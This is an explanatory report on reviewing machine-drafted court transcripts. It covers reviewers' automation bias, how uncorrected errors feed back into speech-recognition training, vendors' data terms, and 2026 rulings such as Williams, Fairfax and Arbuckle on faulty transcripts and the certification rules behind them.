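*Check the box!* describes an experiment in which 93 people used an AI system to help select job candidates. The researchers warned one group that the system made errors, told a second group that they were responsible for the decision, and gave a control group neither message. On the first task, the warned group spent an average of 74 seconds on one set of detailed pages, compared with 48 seconds for the control group. But they spent much less time than the control group on the pages one level up, and individual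 times varied widely. The warning may have changed where people looked more than how much they checked.

A court could bring its measurements together in a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The University of York's *Policy brief explores safe use of speech recognition in policing* (2026) reports that speech scientists and AI safety researchers have jointly called for careful management, rigorous testing and human oversight of speech recognition tools. A safety case is one way to organize that testing. For example, a court might claim that its certified transcripts average no more than one meaning-changing error an hour. To support that claim, it would need error counts for its own courtrooms and speakers, the share of planted errors its reviewers catch, and regular audits of finished transcripts.

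Writing the argument down makes gaps obvious, though it catches no errors by itself. A court that has tested its software but never its reviewers would have nothing to put under the second heading. For court transcripts this is still an idea, and most courts couldn't complete such a document today because they haven't taken the measurements.

### Would certified reporters do better?

Court reporters can reasonably object that they differ from the students and online workers in these experiments. Reporters are trained to listen for exact words, many of them were in the room when the witness spoke, and they sign their names to the transcript.

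Some evidence supports the argument about training. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares experiments that found automation bias with those that didn't. Many of the studies that found it used online workers doing unfamiliar tasks. Three that used experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence, and the four that found no bias all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. If reporters are like those experts, tests on the general public will overstate how many errors reporters miss.

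Expertise doesn't always protect reviewers much from missing errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists did almost as well when the suggestion was right (79.7%) but much worse when it was wrong (19.8%). Rating a mammogram takes more judgment than comparing a word with a recording, so reporters should do better than this on clear audio, though the two tasks are more alike when an answer is mumbled.

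Having been in the room should also help, because the reporter first heard the answer without a draft to influence them and may remember that the witness denied something. But Fraser and Kinoshita's students also listened before they read anything, and many changed their minds within minutes, though they had often been confident about what they heard. A reporter reviewing a hearing from last year has a much weaker memory to check the text against.

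Knowing the case can also create expectations. Harrington gives an example from the forensic expert Richard Rhodes. He transcribed a recording that police believed was about the weight of drugs, but the speakers were discussing how much they could lift at the gym. Knowing names and places helps reporters spell them, but it could also make reporters more likely to hear the answer they expect.

The evidence on personal liability is the weakest. Beck and colleagues found no consistent benefit from paying people for accuracy, but a small bonus is very different from the risk of losing a license. In the hiring experiment, the group told it was responsible spent 55 seconds on the detailed pages, little more than the control group's 48. An instruction in an experiment isn't a fair test of a professional's legal duty either.

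A signature can make other people check less carefully. Kate Haworth told the Public Services Committee about an English or Welsh police force in which typists signed a statement that their interview transcripts were accurate, then sent them to officers with a note saying "Please check." The officers assumed the typists' signatures made the typists responsible, and left the text alone. The typists didn't think they were responsible, so nobody may have been checking. A court that uses both an agency editor and a certifying reporter could have the same problem unless it says exactly who must listen to what.

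There appears to be no published experiment that measures how many errors certified court reporters miss when they correct machine drafts of testimony. The Philadelphia reporters who transcribed African American English worked without drafts, and the medical transcriptionists were correcting dictation. It would be fairly simple to give certified reporters recordings of old hearings along with drafts that contain known errors, and to have another group type the same passages without a draft. Some of the hearings could be ones the reporters had attended. The comparisons would show how much of the problem is due to priming and whether having been in the room helps.

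## Technical studies of corrections used to train speech recognition

If a reviewer changes "moody" to "muddy" and a vendor trains its software on the corrected transcript, the correction may also improve later drafts, but any errors the reviewer missed go into the training data too. Engineers have studied both effects, mostly with audiobooks, voice commands and television. Their work explains well how these effects arise but is a less reliable guide to how large they would be in a court.

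### From a corrected transcript to a better draft

Speech recognition models are trained on short audio clips paired with the words spoken in them. The transcript of a five-hour hearing is one long document, so the vendor first has to align it with the recording. Alignment software finds where each word starts and ends in the audio, and the vendor cuts the recording and transcript into matching segments.

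Errors in a transcript can upset the timing when software aligns it with audio. *FuseAlign* (2026) aligned the same audio with a hand-corrected transcript and with two machine transcripts. The software misplaced 0.38% of words by more than 300 milliseconds with the hand-corrected text, 0.43% with text from a system called Scribe and 1.71% with text from Whisper. The comparison covered only words that the machine transcripts had right, so the wrong words probably threw off the timing of their neighbors. Even the worst figure is small, and alignment is unlikely to be the main problem.

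Next, the vendor filters out clips that look unreliable, often using the model's confidence scores. Kuhn and colleagues found that, in every system they tested, words with higher scores were more likely to be right, so this filter should remove a lot of garbled text. But it can also remove good corrections. If the model gives "moody" a high score and the reviewer changes it to "muddy", the text and audio appear not to match. The vendor may then discard that clip and keep the ones in which the reviewer left "moody" unchanged.

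The clips that remain are used for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. For each word w in the transcript, the training program calculates a penalty:

penalty = −log P(w | audio, earlier words)

The penalty is 2.3 if the model gave "muddy" a probability of 10%, and 0.1 if it gave 90%. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the total penalty over many clips, which makes the transcript's words more probable when the model processes similar audio. The program calculates the penalty as if the transcript were correct, so if the transcript has "moody", the adjustments make "moody" more probable.

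Fine-tuning doesn't always need much audio. *SURE-Tagger* (2026) grouped recordings by speech conditions and used the model's error rate in each group to choose about one hour of training audio. Fine-tuning on that hour reduced the overall error rate from 5.50% to 4.71%. A court might improve its model more with an hour of carefully corrected bench conferences than with many hours of a judge reading rulings.

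A custom vocabulary is a simpler method that leaves the model unchanged. A user gives the software a list of names, streets and legal terms, which it then treats as more likely. A clerk could add the surnames from the day's cases each morning. Microsoft warns that listed words take priority over more common ones, so a long list with unnecessary entries can make the results worse. For example, if a court lists a witness named Knott, the software might write "Knott" where somebody said "not". A separate list for each case would reduce that risk.

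People can also give a few corrected examples to a large language model, which then edits the draft. In *An Exploratory Framework for LLM-assisted Human Annotation of Speech Datasets*, Johnson, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) report that even a small set of good examples significantly improved the word error rate and the recognition of names. People had to annotate only 5% of each call. For a court, though, the model is another program that can replace an odd-looking word with a plausible one.

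### Learning for one user and for everyone

A vocabulary list or a fine-tuned model can be kept for one reporter or one court. This suits voice writers well, because the software transcribes the same person every day. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (2026) suggests that a user's own recordings could be valuable for people whose speech is hard to recognize, but does not test this hypothesis.

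One court's recordings would soon include many hours of speech from the judge and local prosecutors, but most witnesses testify only once. Training on those recordings would therefore help least with witnesses' voices, though their exact words are often the ones in dispute.

A vendor's shared model learns from many customers' corrections. Corrections from one county might help it transcribe a similar accent in another, but errors that reviewers miss can spread in the same way. The amount of training material may be very large. Rev, a transcription company whose customers include lawyers, has people correct machine drafts. Miller reports in *Human–machine collaboration in transcription* that Rev has more than 72,000 transcribers, who handle over 15,000 hours of media a week. That total covers all kinds of recordings, and Miller doesn't say how much of it Rev uses for training.

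Axon, which makes police body cameras, says in its *Detailed Use Case Description* that it trains its speech recognition on officers' corrections and short matching audio clips, inside the customer's own secure environment. A court considering a similar arrangement should ask whether the retrained model also stays in that environment, or only the audio.

### What an ordinary transcription error costs

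In *HTEC* (2023), Sun and colleagues cite a finding that each additional percentage point of transcript error raises the trained model's error rate by about 2% of its existing value. For example, a model that gets 10% of words wrong would get about 10.2% wrong if its training transcripts had one more percentage point of error.

In *Human Transcription Quality Improvement* (2023), Gao, Sun and colleagues had online workers transcribe audiobooks for which the correct text was available. They trained one copy of a model on about ten hours of the workers' transcripts, in which 5.97% of words were wrong, and another on the correct text. On clear recordings, the copy trained on the workers' transcripts had an error rate of 5.53%, compared with 4.83% for the other. That is a relative increase of 14.5%, or about 2.4% for each percentage point of transcript error. Across their four comparisons, which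 included harder recordings and a different setup, the increase ranged from 1.4% to 2.4% per point.

By this measure, the errors a careful reviewer misses would do little harm to a model trained on the transcripts. Training on transcripts that were 99.5% accurate, as English Crown Court contracts require, would raise a model's error rate by about 1% in relative terms. For a model with the Irish courts' error rate of 2.2%, that is about two extra errors in an hour of 9,000 words.

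Collecting more transcripts of the same quality may not remove the effect. Gao and colleagues also trained a larger model on up to 80 hours of audio with 5% transcript error, and it still did worse than the same model trained on clean text. They cite Chen, King and Droppo's 2021 study of simulated errors, which found that missing words were especially hard to make up for. This matters for courts because missing words were a growing share of the errors left in medical notes after each stage of review.

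But the audiobook workers typed what they heard without a machine draft, and different people tend to make different mistakes. The 2% rule therefore may not hold when reviewers leave the software's errors in place.

Sun and colleagues built software to catch errors in human transcripts before they are used for training. The first part compares a person's transcript with a separate speech recognition transcript, considering how the words sound, and marks words likely to be wrong. The second part suggests replacements. Used alone, the software reduced the error rate of human transcripts by a relative 2.2% on one collection and 4.5% on another. When five professional annotators used it on 1,000 clips, their combined error rate fell by 15.1%, though individual reductions ranged from less than 1% to 26%.

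Those clips averaged under three seconds, and the software was developed on voice assistant commands, so results could differ for a witness's long answers. The software also reduced errors caused by a lack of subject knowledge by only 7%, compared with 18% for misheard words. Mistakes with legal terms the transcriber doesn't know would count as a lack of subject knowledge.

The bigger difficulty for courts is that the annotators in *HTEC* typed their transcripts before seeing any suggestions, whereas court reviewers start from a machine draft. If a reviewer misses an error such as "moody" in the draft, comparing the result with the same system's transcript won't reveal it, because both contain the word. Using another company's system should help, unless it makes the same error.

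### When the missed error is the machine's own guess

Suppose a vendor has 100 clips of people saying "muddy". The software can't distinguish the clips by their sound or the surrounding words, and it drafts "moody" every time. Reviewers correct 45 of the drafts and miss the other 55.

If the vendor trains the model until its probabilities match these transcripts, it will give "moody" a probability of about 55% and "muddy" about 45%. The software prints the more probable word, so the next 100 drafts will all have "moody" again, despite the 45 corrections.

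Now suppose people type the same 100 clips without a draft and make a different typo in each of 55 transcripts. These transcripts are just as inaccurate, with 45 out of 100 right. But "muddy" now has a probability of 45% and each typo only 1%, so the software prints "muddy" every time.

Real training is more complicated than this example because the model also draws on what it learned earlier and often has useful context. The example still shows why the type of error matters as well as the number, since random typos are spread over many wrong answers while machine errors that reviewers miss all reinforce the same one.

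It also shows that corrections can work very well. If the reviewers had fixed 55 clips instead of 45, the software would have switched to "muddy". The result depends on how often reviewers catch a particular error, which can be much lower than their average catch rate. In the York experiment, only 40% of participants corrected "Yeah I know", so the wrong phrase would have outnumbered the right one in training data made from their transcripts.

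*A Recorded Debating Dataset* warned in 2017 that correcting machine drafts can bias the resulting reference transcripts, because inexperienced or less conscientious transcribers may leave mistakes in. This bias can also distort a vendor's tests. If the speaker said "muddy" but the reference kept the draft's "moody", a new version of the software that gets the word right is marked wrong. To avoid this, the vendor needs some test transcripts typed by people who never saw a draft.

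Training a speech recognition model on uncorrected transcripts can make it less accurate. In *Refining Transcripts With TV Subtitles by Prompt-Based Weakly Supervised Training of ASR* (2025), researchers fine-tuned two sizes of Whisper on machine-made transcripts. The medium model's error rate fell to 13.05%, but the large model's rose to 21.49%. The researchers think the large model may have reinforced its own errors. When they also gave the models television subtitles, the error rates were 11.54% for the medium model and 11.37% for the large one. Subtitles aren't word for word, but they gave the models information beyond their own output.

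No reviewer had corrected those transcripts, so the result is closest to what would happen if a court's reviewers skipped the audio. A vendor that trains on entire signed transcripts can't tell whether the reviewer checked an unchanged sentence against the audio. With playback records, the vendor could leave out passages that nobody played.

Many developers train on imperfect transcripts because good ones are scarce. For example, *Robust Assamese Speech Recognition through Controlled Fine-Tuning of Whisper Models* (2026) describes adding recordings on which validators agreed less because too few were well checked. *WST* (2025) explains that most speech recognition training assumes the transcript matches the speech perfectly and that errors can significantly reduce performance. Its developers are among those working on training methods that tolerate faulty text.

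Such methods generally let the model give less weight to words that fit the audio badly. This should work well for typos, which the model rates as improbable, but much less well for "moody", which it already rates as more likely than the alternatives. No one seems to have published a measurement of the size of this feedback loop in court transcripts.

### Edited transcripts and literal speech

A transcript can be acceptable to a court and still match the audio poorly. If a witness says "I'm, um, gonna leave" and the reviewer types "I'm going to leave", software trained on that correction learns to drop the hesitation and expand "gonna", and may then do the same for a court that wants every word. Transcripts also contain text that nobody spoke, such as page headings and notes that a recess began. A vendor has to remove this text before training, or the software may learn to produce it during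 silences.

Heuser, Kendall and colleagues (2024), in *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts of African American English*, compared four human and two machine transcripts of the same ten hours of interviews. The human transcripts had word error rates of about 10% to 20% when compared with one another, though all were made by professionals or researchers. The most common type of difference identified was in how literally the transcripts recorded hesitations, repetitions and false starts, followed by differences in dialect grammar.

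Rev's software produced transcripts most like those of Rev's own transcribers, whose work had trained it. In its style guide, Rev told them to use "English grammar conventions" while preserving the integrity of what was said, which is ambiguous when a speaker's dialect has its own grammar. Heuser and colleagues, several of whom worked at Rev, thought both the transcribers and the software might be changing the speech to be closer to standard English. The comparison can't prove where any one change came from, and the software is now at least two years old.

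In African American English, "He be working late" means he often works late. If a reviewer changes it to "He's working late", the sentence may now be about a single night. Software trained on enough of these edits could start making the change itself. The next reviewer would see a fluent draft with no sign of the original grammar.

### What vendors may do with the corrections

Vendors' terms differ widely, even between products from the same company. Rev states in *AI Training Opt-Out* that it may use customers' content, including content sent for human transcription, to continuously train its own models, but not for generative AI. In *Your Data Stays Yours*, Rev tells legal customers that they can opt out at any time. Training is therefore the default, and a law firm that doesn't opt out has in effect agreed to it.

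Stenograph, which makes shorthand machines and software, takes the opposite position for Check It, a product that compares a stenographer's transcript with one from the company's Phoenix engine and highlights the differences. It promises not to store users' information or use their audio or transcripts to refine the engine. The stenographers' transcripts would be unusually good training data because stenographers write them before seeing the machine's version.

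The terms for the company's online platform for legal proceedings are much broader. Stenograph's *End-User License Agreement* allows the company to use any data on its systems for any business purpose once the data is fully anonymized, and to use customers' content as needed to improve its products. But Stenograph's *Privacy & Cookies Statement* lists transcription data among the information used to perform its services, not among the information used to improve them. The two documents could be consistent if the company improves its products only with anonymized material, but a court would be wise to get written confirmation of this.

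Under its data processing terms, Verbit adapts accuracy and vocabulary to each customer as part of the service, and may also process de-identified data from customers' content for general purposes. Removing names to de-identify the data takes out some of the words that courts most need the software to learn. De-identification may also fail to hide a speaker's identity if the vendor keeps the original audio, because people can recognize a voice.

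In *Modernizing Court Records* (2026), Verbit advises courts to track error rates and adjust speech recognition models accordingly, but doesn't discuss whose transcripts it would use to adjust them.

Witnesses have little say in how their data is used. Both Verbit and Stenograph make the customer responsible for having the legal right or consent to share personal information. Verbit keeps voice-derived data between sessions only if the customer chooses this, and most customers must first get the speaker's consent. This protects speakers more than an account-wide opt-out does, but it covers only speaker identification, and a witness under subpoena may not feel free to refuse.

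Sealed hearings need their own rule. Stenograph's clause on anonymized data makes no exception for them, although it is subject to privacy law and any other contract that applies. Rev's transcribers sign non-disclosure agreements, according to Rev's *Privacy And Security*, but these restrict what people reveal and don't stop the company from training on a file. If a judge seals a hearing after a vendor has trained on it, deleting the recording won't undo the training.

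The simplest protection is to keep the audio away from the vendor. Stenograph's software for voice writers now includes a Speechmatics speech engine that runs entirely on the reporter's computer, so the audio doesn't have to leave it. The vendor then gets no corrections to train on unless someone sends them.

### Who benefits from the reporter's work

Under Stenograph's platform agreement, users own their content, but the company gets a royalty-free license to use it. The company also gets a permanent, royalty-free license to "feedback", defined broadly enough to include data resulting from use of the service. This could plausibly cover corrections, although the agreement doesn't mention them.

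These corrections have a market value. Gao and colleagues put the standard price of transcription in the United States at around $90 per hour of speech, so a vendor would pay about $45,000 to commission 500 hours of corrected audio. Rev argues that customers get better service in return. But when the customer is a court or an agency, the reporter who made the corrections gets no share of the benefit and may later compete with the improved software.

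In public, reporters have argued mostly about jobs and accuracy. Accuracy is a concern in both an NCRA white paper and a 2024 ABA Journal article. Reporters also raised concerns when Stenograph introduced Phoenix. In an open letter signed by its president, Anir Dutta, Stenograph (2021) replied that stenography remained its core business, that it had doubled its stenography engineering teams and that speech recognition would make stenographers more productive. The letter didn't address whether customers' transcripts would train the engine. The later promise for Check It addresses this, but only for that product.

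## Court rulings on faulty transcripts

Some errors that reviewers miss end up in front of a judge. Several courts ruled on faulty transcripts in 2026, and the cases show how a wrong word or speaker label can affect litigation. They don't show how often this happens, because an error appears in a ruling only if someone noticed it and the judge thought it worth mentioning. No court appears to have reversed a judgment in 2025 or 2026 because of uncorrected errors in a machine draft, or to have punished a court reporter for leaving them in.

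### A closing argument in the judge's name

Rashaan Williams appealed to the Indiana Court of Appeals after receiving a 40-year sentence for selling drugs to a man who overdosed and died. In a footnote to the July 23, 2026 decision, Judge Paul Felix listed errors in the transcript the appeal judges had to work from. Numerous typos changed the meaning of testimony, questions or objections, and some witnesses and lawyers had the wrong names. The transcript attributed the prosecution's closing argument to the trial judge, along with a motion that the prosecution had "presumably" made. It attributed an objection that presumably came from Williams to the bailiff. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Notes Apparent AI-Generated Errors in Court Reporter's Transcript* reproduces the footnote.

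The appeal judges in Felix seem to have worked out the speakers from context, since the footnote doesn't mention anyone replaying the audio. They could tell that an objection labeled as the bailiff's was mislabeled, because bailiffs don't make objections. Without the audio, though, they would have had no way to spot a wrong word that made sense, so the footnote probably covers only some of the errors.

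Felix wrote that the errors complicated the review but did not substantially impede it. The court upheld the conviction, according to *Η AI έγραψε τα πρακτικά μιας δίκης* on the Greek site LiFO. Felix held the court reporter responsible for the transcript because Indiana's reporters certify that their transcripts are correct. Felix also wrote that anyone using AI must proofread the result. Beyond this reminder, the footnote includes no penalty or order for a corrected version.

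The court did not establish that the reporter had used AI. Felix inferred it from the types of errors and wrote only that generative AI "may have assisted". 404 Media's headline, *A Court Reporter Submitted AI-Generated Errors in Official Court Transcript, Judge Says*, omitted that caution. Language Log's *"Generative AI" != speech-to-text, diarization etc* (2026), a post on a linguists' blog, objects to the word "generative" and says the errors almost certainly came from a speech recognition draft that the reporter failed to correct. A commenter replied that outsiders did not know which software was involved, and that the reporter might have had an AI assistant revise the text.

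Speech recognition is the most likely explanation. Speaker labels are a known weakness of machine drafts, and anyone who had listened to the trial would be unlikely to mistake a prosecutor's closing argument for the judge speaking. But a hurried typist can also put the wrong name on a long speech, and people misspell names too. The commenter's distinction has some practical importance, because a reviewer who listens to the recording can find places where the software transcribed the audio wrongly, but an AI assistant that revised the text afterward could also have spoiled sentences the reviewer had already checked.

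Felix cited an earlier case, *Orr v. State*, as having identified similar errors. The Indiana Supreme Court's *Indiana Appellate Transfer Action* (2026) shows that Felix also wrote *Orr*, on March 6, 2026, with two different colleagues on the panel. Two such transcripts in under five months could mean that uncorrected drafts are becoming common in Indiana, or that one judge has started to remark on errors that other judges read past. The citation doesn't attribute the errors in *Orr* to AI, so the case is weaker evidence about machine drafts than *Williams* is.

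Orr asked the state's Supreme Court to take the case, and on May 14 all the justices voted to refuse. The court turned down 31 of the 34 cases on that week's list, so the refusal doesn't imply that it approved of the transcript.

Indiana's Supreme Court has held a court reporter in contempt, but for lateness rather than errors. The Indiana Lawyer's *IN Supreme Court finds court reporter in contempt for delays* describes an Allen County reporter who repeatedly missed deadlines for a transcript in a murder appeal and failed to comply with the court's orders. The justices required her to swear to the truth of any future request for more time and warned of harsher penalties. A court can easily prove a missed deadline from its own files, but to prove that a reporter signed a transcript without checking it, somebody would have to compare the text with the audio and find out how the reporter had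 worked.

### The transcript a Virginia court would not release

*Fairfax v. Fairfax* concerned an uncertified machine transcript. The Circuit Court in Fairfax County, Virginia, had recently begun giving such transcripts to parties who needed them. Software writes the text, and nobody checks or corrects it. The transcripts are for information only, and nobody may rely on them unless all the parties agree and the court allows it.

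On April 17, 2026, Lauren Burke, apparently an independent writer, asked for the transcript of a child custody trial involving Justin Fairfax, a former lieutenant governor of Virginia. Burke was neither a party nor a witness. Judge Timothy McEvoy reviewed the transcript and refused the request on May 22. McEvoy found the text "replete with errors, omissions, and other inaccuracies" and ordered that it not be released. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Refuses to Release Auto-Generated Transcript in Justin Fairfax Child Custody Trial* reproduces the order.

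The order blames no one for the errors, which fits the terms on which the court offers these transcripts. It also gives no count or examples, so it can't be compared with the Irish courts' rate of two errors per hundred words. A judge who had presided over a trial and found the transcript "replete with errors" might be describing a much worse draft than the Irish ones, or might be less tolerant of a similar one. At five errors a page, a transcript of several hundred pages would contain well over a thousand errors.

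McEvoy's main concern was the best interests of the children, as it must be in a custody case, and McEvoy treated the risk that readers would misunderstand the trial as a threat to those interests. Someone who attended the trial might recognize a garbled answer, but a stranger could take it as what the witness said, and the error could then be repeated in an article. In a contract dispute, another judge might release an equally bad transcript with a warning on every page.

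A qualified court reporter had attended the trial, and McEvoy noted that the parties should be able to get a certified transcript from that person. The order doesn't say whether Burke could get one. The Volokh Conspiracy assumes that he could, but that it would cost at least hundreds of dollars. A writer without a publisher's budget may not be able to afford that. The free draft existed because certified transcripts are expensive, and the court withheld it because it was bad. A cheaper certified transcript would solve both problems, but somebody would have to pay for the hours of listening.

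### One word in a police interview

In *United States v. Smith*, prosecutors in Michigan gave the defense and the court a machine transcript of a recorded police interview to make the audio easier to follow. No court reporter had reviewed the transcript, and it was not a court record or the evidence itself, which was the recording.

Two detectives in the city of Taylor interviewed the defendant on August 1, 2025, the day after his arrest. eDiscovery Today (2026) reports that on the recording, he asked, "Do I need to have an attorney here?" as one of them began reading him his rights. The transcript had "But I need to have an attorney here" instead.

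Under American law, police must stop questioning a suspect who asks for a lawyer, but only if the request is clear and unambiguous. Asking whether one needs a lawyer doesn't qualify. The sentence in the transcript is much more likely to qualify, and the detectives had continued the interview. The defendant wanted the court to exclude what he told them, along with evidence from the police's entry into his home.

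Judge Terrence Berg listened to the recording and corrected the transcript in a footnote. On June 15, 2026, he ruled that the defendant had never clearly asked for a lawyer, and refused to exclude the interview or the other evidence. He did not hold anyone responsible for the error, and had little reason to, since the prosecutors had also supplied the recording and had not presented the transcript as verified.

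Only one of the eight words and the question mark were wrong, and a suspect might say the resulting sentence at that moment. Berg had the draft and still heard the question clearly, which suggests that priming does little harm when the audio is good and the listener has a reason to listen for the exact words.

Patrice (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Gave Defendant His Constitutional Right To Counsel*, blames the law more than the software, because courts have made the right to a lawyer so hard to invoke. That may be so, but while the rule stands, transcribers have to treat the first word of a possible request for a lawyer as seriously as a name or a date.

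The software's mistake favored the defendant, so everyone had a reason to check the passage. The opposite error would be more dangerous. If a suspect says "But I need to have an attorney here" and the draft records this as a question, anyone reading only the text will conclude that the police did nothing wrong. The suspect might remember the words differently, but his lawyer would discover the error only by taking the claim seriously enough to play the tape.

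### A false certificate in Nova Scotia

In *Arbuckle v. Tanner*, a father representing himself appealed a parenting and child support order. The rules of the Nova Scotia Court of Appeal normally require the appellant to have a certified court reporter prepare the transcript. The father certified that he had ordered the transcript from a transcription company, then filed one he had made with AI tools. It included a certification in the name of a real transcriber, who had never given it.

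The mother's lawyer, Lynn Connors, first noticed that the self-represented litigant's transcript was incomplete. The court gave him another chance, and he filed a second version. Mach (2026) reports in *Nova Scotia court tosses out self-represented litigant's appeal after he blames AI* that Connors then compared the second version with a transcript she had ordered independently and found 39 discrepancies. Connors also contacted the transcriber named on both of his versions, who said she had prepared neither.

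According to the law firm Gardiner Roberts' *Litigant's Misuse Of AI Significantly Contributes To Dismissal Of His Unperfected Appeal* (2026), the father's version of the transcript contained testimony that the witness never gave and left out whole exchanges between the lawyers and the judge. In his written argument, he cited the transcript 24 times and accused the trial judge of attributing "phantom testimony" to him.

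He admitted using AI in late July and said that a tool had, without his knowledge, copied the certification from another transcript on his computer. He argued that the testimony he relied on still matched the recording and that he could easily obtain a proper transcript. Justice Robin Gogan dismissed the appeal on August 12, 2026. Gogan wrote that the case was "not about a rogue AI tool" and held him responsible for what he had filed. His long record of unsuccessful litigation also counted against him.

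This ruling was about deception, so it doesn't indicate how the court would treat a certified reporter who honestly missed 39 errors. It's also unclear how much of the text came from speech recognition. The father had given his tools access to the case files on his computer, and a tool that generates text from documents can make up an answer in ways that a program transcribing audio usually doesn't.

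The way Connors caught the father is more useful to other courts. Comparing two separately made transcripts exposed missing exchanges and wrong words that a closer reading of the father's version could not have revealed. But Connors's client had to get a second transcript to find out that the first was false. LIANS, which insures Nova Scotia's lawyers, says they increasingly need to check their opponents' documents as well as their own. If they can't trust the certificate on an opponent's transcript, they bear some of the cost of reviewing it.

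### Failed recordings and "blah blah blah"

Human error and equipment failures left courts with unusable records long before machines drafted transcripts. ABA Journal's *Court reporters are fighting back against generative AI* describes *Cleveland v. McGervey*, in which an Ohio municipal court convicted a defendant of aggravated disorderly conduct in 2020. The appeal court found that the trial court had not switched on its audio system until after the prosecution began cross-examination. It ordered a new trial because too much of the record was missing for a meaningful review. About four years earlier, a North Carolina appeal court had also ordered a new trial after a malfunction lost crucial parts of the victim's testimony.

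No reviewer could have repaired either record, even with excellent software. These failures are only a limited argument against recording, because a stenographer can fail just as badly.

After a New York jury convicted Joseph Meyers of murder and arson, his appeal lawyer discovered that the main stenographer had typed "blah blah blah", "omitted" or meaningless characters in place of what people said. No transcript existed for three days of jury selection, the opening statements or the day of the verdict, and most of the day of closing arguments was missing. In *The People &c. v. Joseph A. Meyers* (May 26, 2026), Chief Judge Wilson called the transcript "utterly inexcusable", but New York's highest court upheld the convictions.

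It could do so because a lower court had reconstructed the record. Over four days, that court questioned the trial judge, the judge's law clerk, two court clerks, and the prosecutors and defense lawyers from the trial. It also had 124 pages of the judge's notes. There seems to have been no recording available. The order for the reconstruction dates from 2021, so the stenographer's failure prolonged the appeal by about five years.

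New York courts presume that a trial was conducted properly, and losing the transcript doesn't overturn that presumption. To get a new trial without a reconstruction hearing, the defendant has to show that the hearing would be futile. Once the record has been reconstructed, the defendant must identify an issue for appeal that the court can't properly review because of the remaining gaps. Meyers identified no such issue. The missing days contained no witness testimony, and the hearing recovered the substance of the answers that the stenographer had garbled.

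Wilson contrasted this with an earlier case, *People v. Rivera*, in which the court reversed. There the whole transcript was lost, 23 years had passed, the trial judge was dead, and the defendant had amnesia and knew no English during the trial. The court took the same general approach in *People v. Salas* in June 2025. According to New York Appellate Digest's (2025) summary of the ruling, a missing transcript of the answer to a jury's question does not require reversal if the court can reconstruct it.

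Readers could see from the stenographer's "blah blah blah" that something was missing, and Wilson found that the sense of many damaged sentences was still clear from the surrounding words. Speech recognition would more likely have filled the gap with readable text. Meyers could prove that his transcript was defective by pointing at the page, but a defendant whose denial had been transcribed as a fluent admission would first have to persuade a court that there was anything to reconstruct. Memory would be a weak basis for that argument five years later. The recording could settle the question in minutes, as it did in Michigan, if the court had kept it.

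### Errors that never reach a ruling

In all of these cases, something prompted a closer look. Felix saw speaker labels that made no sense, Connors had a second transcript, and Berg had a legal question that depended on one sentence. Usually nothing similar draws attention to a wrong word in an ordinary answer. A lawyer who notices the error has little reason to raise it unless it affects a ground of appeal, and a judge who can decide the case without mentioning it often will. Connecticut's very low number of challenged transcripts could therefore mean that the unchallenged ones were good or that nobody had checked them.

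Publicity also affects which cases become known. Felix's remark about AI was in a footnote to an unremarkable drug appeal, and it became widely known because Rob Freund, a lawyer, posted it on X. Judges may have criticized many human transcripts in similar footnotes that nobody shared. If errors blamed on AI attract more attention, a list of known cases will overstate AI's share of bad transcripts. The list could also understate AI's share, because reporters don't have to admit using a machine draft, and readers can't tell from a fluent error whether a person or a machine made it.

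So the rulings can't show whether reviewed machine drafts are more or less reliable than stenographers' transcripts, but they do show that badly checked transcripts reach appeal courts with a certificate attached. A court that suspects a machine draft could learn much more by ordering the reporter to disclose how the transcript was made, check it against the audio and file a list of every change. In *Williams*, such an order would have shown whether AI was used, which was otherwise a guess, and whether the errors Felix could see were most of the errors or only a few.

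## Rules and contracts on who answers for errors

In *Williams*, Indiana appellate judges held the court reporter responsible for a faulty transcript because the reporter had certified it. American court rules generally make whoever signs the transcript responsible for its wording, no matter who or what wrote the first draft. But certificates differ in what the signer promises, and contracts affect whether the reporter, the agency or the software vendor pays for a mistake.

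### What the signature promises

Indiana Courts' *Rule 28. Preparation Of Transcript By Court Reporter* requires the reporter to certify that the transcript "is correct". The current version took effect on July 1, 2026. Under Indiana Courts' *Rule 11. Duties Of Court Reporter*, the reporter may hire outside transcribers for all or part of the work but must still certify the result. So if those transcribers use speech recognition, the reporter answers for the software's errors as well as theirs, even though Rule 28 doesn't mention AI.

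In a pilot project covering 20 appeals, the Indiana Court of Appeals (2012) had outside firms, instead of court reporters, prepare and certify the transcripts. A firm that chooses its own methods and certifies the result has a direct reason to check its work, whereas under Rule 11 a reporter can end up certifying a transcript made with methods someone else chose.

Under the Missouri Supreme Court's *Certification of Transcript* (1978), as amended up to 2019, the transcriber of a recorded case certifies only that the transcript faithfully copies the recording. If the microphone missed a witness's "not" at the hearing, the transcriber can honestly sign a transcript without it.

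The U.S. Courts' *Guide to Judiciary Policy* (2022) has separate sample certificates for reporters who took the record themselves, people transcribing someone else's shorthand notes, and people transcribing a recording. The Ohio Third District Court of Appeals' *Certificate (Partial Transcript)* (2025) has its own wording.

| Signer | What the certificate vouches for | What the signer worked from |
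|---|---|---|
| Indiana court reporter | The transcript "is correct" | Not stated |
| Missouri transcriber | "a true and accurate reproduction of the recording" | The recording |
| Federal stenographer or voice writer | "a correct transcript from the record of proceedings" | Their own notes or dictation |
| Federal transcriber of another person's notes | "a true and correct transcript, to the best of my ability" | Shorthand notes supplied by the court |
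| Federal transcriber of a recording | "a correct transcript from the official electronic sound recording" | The recording |
| Ohio Third District court reporter | "a true and complete transcript", "as transcribed by me" | Not stated |

Only the federal certificate for transcripts of another person's notes includes "to the best of my ability". The phrase makes sense there, since stenographers use personal abbreviations that a colleague may misread. But a recording of two people mumbling over each other can be just as hard to transcribe, and whoever transcribes it must certify the transcript as correct without any qualifier.

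A reporter who was in the room can in principle vouch for things the audio missed. Federal policy limits this advantage by making the lawyers, and sometimes the judge, responsible for describing significant gestures aloud. If nobody describes a gesture, it may be missing from the transcript even though a reporter was watching.

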